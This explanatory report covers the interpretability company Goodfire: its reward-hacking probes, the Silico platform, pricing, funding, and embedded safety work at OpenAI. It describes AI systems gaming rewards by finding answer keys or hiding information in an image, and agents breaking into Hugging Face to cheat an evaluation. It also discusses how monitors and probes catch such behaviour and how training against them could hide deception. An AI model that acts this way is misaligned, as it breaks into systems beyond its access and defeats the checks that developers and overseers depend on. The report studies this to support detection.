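Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task's designer wanted, for instance by finding the answer key to a coding test. It became a prominent problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Two months later, Goodfire reported in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that it had found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents.

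Those rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution, which is clearly cheating when the instructions forbid it, but also reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do and still solve the problem properly.

The researchers applied difference-in-means, the simple method that had beaten SAEs in the Stanford comparison, to short artificial coding examples and found an internal signal for reward hacking. They then looked for internet text that activated the signal strongly. One passage described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in an image so that it could cheat at converting photographs to maps. Since neither passage resembles the coding examples, the signal probably tracks something like gaming a measure in general. The post's title claims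 more than this, because a signal can accompany cheating without the model "knowing" anything in the human sense.

Probes built to detect the signal caught some cases missed by a language model that monitored the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Goodfire suggested using the probes to pause a run while the agent is cheating, or to find broken and impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Repairing a task doesn't directly train the model against the signal. Goodfire is also studying how to stop models from learning to cheat at all. If that means rewarding them when the probes don't detect the signal, the earlier objection applies. Nanda had named reward hacking as a case where such training might make deception harder to detect.

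Goodfire launched monitors as a product in October 2026. Probes add little computation to monitoring because they reuse activations the model has already computed. A second language model used as a monitor has to process each exchange again, which Goodfire called slow and prohibitively expensive.

When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alerts false. Suppose a probe caught 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If one session in a thousand were malicious, a million sessions would produce 900 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in fifty would be real. Such a probe makes more sense as a first filter, with a slower and more expensive monitor checking only the flagged sessions, about 5% of the total. Prasad and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for their hallucination probes, with a more expensive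 checker taking over when a probe's result is uncertain.

### Silico and the 2024 plan

Goodfire sells much of this work through Silico, a platform it opened to early users in April 2026. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* lists five uses for developers: seeing which features drive a prediction, checking a model's internals for general faults such as too little training, finding the cause of a specific failure, improving the model's behaviour, and helping it generalise from less data. Silico also includes an AI agent for running experiments. According to AI Engineer, the agent takes a research goal, plans the work, runs it across many computers and returns results that a person can inspect.

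| The 2024 plan | What happened to it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A workspace for finding and fixing faults in models | Survived as Silico, with the experiment-running agent added |
| A map from a model's internals to concepts | Survived, with SAEs now one tool among several |
| Turning features up and down by hand | Lost its central place; Goodfire withdrew support for Ember's API |
| Changing behaviour without retraining | Gave way to better control over training |
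| Tools for ordinary software developers | Gave way to tools for companies that train or adapt their own models |
| A focus on language models | Widened to biology, robotics and vision |

Data debugging and commercial monitors were new. Scientific discovery was mostly new, although some of Ember's early users were already looking for scientific knowledge inside specialised models.

The most striking change is in Goodfire's position on retraining. In 2024 it told developers they could avoid further training. It now accepts that developers will train their models and offers to show them what the training is doing. This also explains why its customers changed. A developer who rents a closed model over the internet can't use Silico on it, because the work requires access to the model's internals and often to its training data.

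## Has interpretability paid off as a commercial bet?

Goodfire's early investors have made large gains on paper, and OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for the company. Goodfire's sales are much harder to determine. Since 2024 it has moved from charging by the amount of text processed to charging for research projects and software subscriptions.

### The argument before there was a company

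In December 2023, after leaving RippleMatch and before starting Goodfire, Ho made the case for AI alignment companies in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that donations limit how far a nonprofit can grow, while a company can raise venture capital and grow much faster. He also expected companies to attract people who might not otherwise work on safety. He accepted that any one venture-backed company was fairly unlikely to succeed.

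Ho expected risk and compliance to provide a market for interpretability. Judging by finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that they would account for a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending, or roughly $5–9 billion of every $100 billion. Interpretability could get only part of this, since the same budget would have to cover audits, security testing and monitoring. Interpretability was one of eleven business ideas in the post, and Ho thought the research was still at an early stage. He expected an interpretability company to give its software away and charge for support and services, perhaps with help from regulations that forced companies to explain their models.

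Apollo Research, the safety organisation that later became one of Ember's first users, warned in a long reply that product work and safety work can diverge, because the pressure to make a profit is more tangible than the pressure to make AI safer. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, probably wrote the reply, since Ho addressed his answer to "Marius". A company that sells a product only to pay for research may move its best people to the product when money is short. Another may start by testing the most advanced models, because they are the riskiest, then discover that only a few developers make them and that many other businesses would pay for tests of ordinary systems. Each step is easy to justify at the time, but it is hard to turn back once some of the investors and staff have joined for the product.

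Another commenter objected that this amounted to saying that people do better safety work when they don't have to worry about profit. The commenter agreed that this was true, but wrote that it only helped people with another source of money, and that safety research was short of money. Ho agreed with Apollo that the business model was critical. His post had already suggested that a company should, as far as possible, make its money from the work that serves its mission.

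Goodfire's work in biology looks a little like Apollo's second example. By its Series B, Goodfire had made scientific discovery one of its platform's two main uses and was working with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. In August 2025 it also announced a partnership with Radical AI, a materials science company. DNA models aren't the systems safety researchers worry about most. But McGrath was extracting knowledge from AlphaZero before he had any customers, so commercial pressure explains at most part of Goodfire's interest in science.

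### What Goodfire has charged

Ember's customers paid by the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one.

Goodfire charges companies $1,000 per user per month for Silico, and planned special prices and grants for safety researchers. Its research projects, in which its own engineers work closely with the customer, cost far more. The price "can easily reach 7 figures", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Balsam from Silico's launch.

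| Product | Price | Sales needed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, smaller model | $0.35 per million tokens | About 2.9 trillion tokens |
| Ember, larger model | $1.90 per million tokens | About 530 billion tokens |
| Research project | Up to seven figures | One large project |
| Silico | $1,000 per seat per month | About 83 seats for a year |

Ember could hardly have become a large business on those terms. Goodfire limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute, so a customer that used the larger model at that limit all year would have processed about 26 billion tokens and paid about $50,000. Goodfire could have raised the limit for big customers, but as of August 2025 Ember's users seem to have been mostly researchers. Contrary Research reported that the number of tokens processed was nearly tripling every month, but did not give the number. Six months later Goodfire withdrew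 support for the API.

Research projects bring in more money, but each one needs scarce, expensive specialists, so revenue can't grow much faster than the staff. With Silico, Goodfire is trying to sell the same expertise as software. But it would need to sell about 4,200 seats at full price to earn $50 million a year from Silico, and the buyers have to be people who train or adapt their own models.

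Neither Goodfire's funding announcements nor Contrary Research's profile gives a revenue figure. Goodfire counts Microsoft among the partners it has worked with "to deploy our technology", but it doesn't say which partners pay or how much.

### In-house teams, free tools and rivals

The companies that most need interpretability are also the best able to do it themselves. Anthropic has one of the strongest research teams in the field, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company will invest heavily to be able to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Large developers can also hire away Goodfire's researchers, and Goodfire can't study their closed models without permission.

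Much of the basic technology is free. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, publishes interpretability software, and Goodfire gave away its own Llama SAEs. This is a problem for Goodfire, and the success of simple methods makes it worse. Its researchers found the signal for reward hacking with difference-in-means, which a competent machine learning team could use without buying anything. Such a team may lack experience in interpreting the results and the engineering to do the work on very large models. In February 2026 Goodfire described how it had collected activations from a model with a trillion parameters. In May it announced that it had passed SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit of security controls that big companies often ask of their suppliers. Both make it easier for Goodfire to sell to large customers, though neither is a scientific breakthrough.

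The specialist rivals that Contrary Research identified in August 2025 were small. Tilde had raised $8 million, little more than Goodfire's seed round, and released a tool for controlling models with SAEs a week before Ember came out. It then moved towards infrastructure for training interpretability models. Wisent, which had raised at most £500,000, sold quick filters built from contrasting examples, an approach closer to difference-in-means than to SAEs. Reticular worked only on protein models. Goodfire had raised $207 million over its three main rounds by February 2026. Based on the reported sums, it could afford far more researchers and computing power than any of these companies.

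A bigger company with existing customers is probably a more serious threat. Weights & Biases, which the cloud company CoreWeave bought in March 2025, already sells software for tracking and monitoring models. It could compete by adding good enough probes to a product its customers already use, even without the best interpretability research.

### The later rounds and the return on the seed

Goodfire raised a $50 million Series A in April 2025. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic also invested. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* gives no valuation. Contrary Research reports a valuation of $200 million, which Goodfire has not confirmed.

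Goodfire raised a $150 million Series B in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and new investors included DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors, though its list ended with "and others".

If the $200 million is right, Goodfire's valuation rose more than sixfold in ten months. Menlo had invested in the seed round before it led the Series A, and B Capital had invested in the Series A before it led the Series B. Existing shareholders know a company better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when its valuation rises. New investors paid the same price in the Series B, which is some reassurance that it wasn't inflated.

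An example gives an idea of what the seed investors may have made. Suppose their $7 million bought 20% of Goodfire, and suppose both later valuations include the new money. Each round creates new shares, which reduces the percentage that earlier investors own:

Series A: $50 million ÷ $200 million = 25% sold, leaving 20% × 0.75 = 15%

Series B: $150 million ÷ $1.25 billion = 12% sold, leaving 15% × 0.88 = 13.2%

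A 13.2% stake in a company worth $1.25 billion is worth $165 million, about 24 times the original investment. At $5 billion, it would be worth $660 million, or about 94 times. At the lower valuation, a fund that had put equal sums into 24 startups would get back about what it invested even if the other 23 returned nothing.

The 20% is an assumption. If the investors bought only 10%, the returns halve to about 12 and 47 times. The example also leaves out any new shares for employees, which would lower the result, and any shares the seed investors bought later. Above all, the gains are only on paper until someone buys the investors' shares, and a startup's valuation can fall as fast as Goodfire's rose.

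### OpenAI's interest

OpenAI came close to offering Goodfire's seed investors a way to sell. Its staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. In a newsletter the same day, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the outlet said the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI.

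According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the report, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. This could mean that the founders expected the company to eventually be worth more than $5 billion, or that they thought it could do more good by staying independent and working with every developer. Mowshowitz left readers to judge the motive for themselves.

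The talks are the best available evidence that a leading AI developer puts a high price on this kind of expertise. They are weaker evidence of the value of Goodfire's products, because OpenAI was dealing with an emergency, and a buyer in that position may pay mainly for a team that it can't quickly hire elsewhere. The reported price was also a figure under discussion, not a signed offer.

### Working inside OpenAI

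The partnership went ahead without a purchase. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November 2026, that Goodfire would place researchers inside the company, as would Apollo Research, METR (an independent evaluator) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The OpenAI agreements give less access than that. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won’t be enough*, reported for NPR that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

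OpenAI said Goodfire would use its platform to analyse the models' internals, in order to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. The passage Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI gives no end date, team size or fee.

The other three groups have the job of checking OpenAI's work:

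- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors.
- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
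- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Transluce disclosed the most about its terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wrote that it would take no payment, although OpenAI would cover computing costs. Transluce controls what its report says, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

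Independent terms don't guarantee enough access to reach a conclusion. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

Mowshowitz thought all four groups were good choices but wrote that Goodfire's role "seems a lot like" contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement supports him, because it presents all four as independent evaluators but describes Goodfire's main job as helping OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had also recently discussed buying Goodfire, which would be a serious conflict of interest for an auditor but matters less for a supplier. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

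Interpretability may still do the most for safety through contract work. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm inside the company that built it long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't see. Apollo's argument is about evaluators in general, but it is stronger for interpretability, because a researcher outside OpenAI can prompt its models but can't read their activations. Someone inside can also compare copies of a model saved at different points in training, and may find out when a bad behavior appeared and which data caused it.

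Balsam holds a similar view about training. He is fairly optimistic about monitoring, according to The Cognitive Revolution, but thinks developers will ultimately have to control what models learn. He also thinks some training techniques are risky enough to avoid. OpenAI's researchers will decide how to use what Goodfire finds. If they train a model against Goodfire's probes, they will take the risk that critics described, with a far more capable model than the one in the hallucination experiment.
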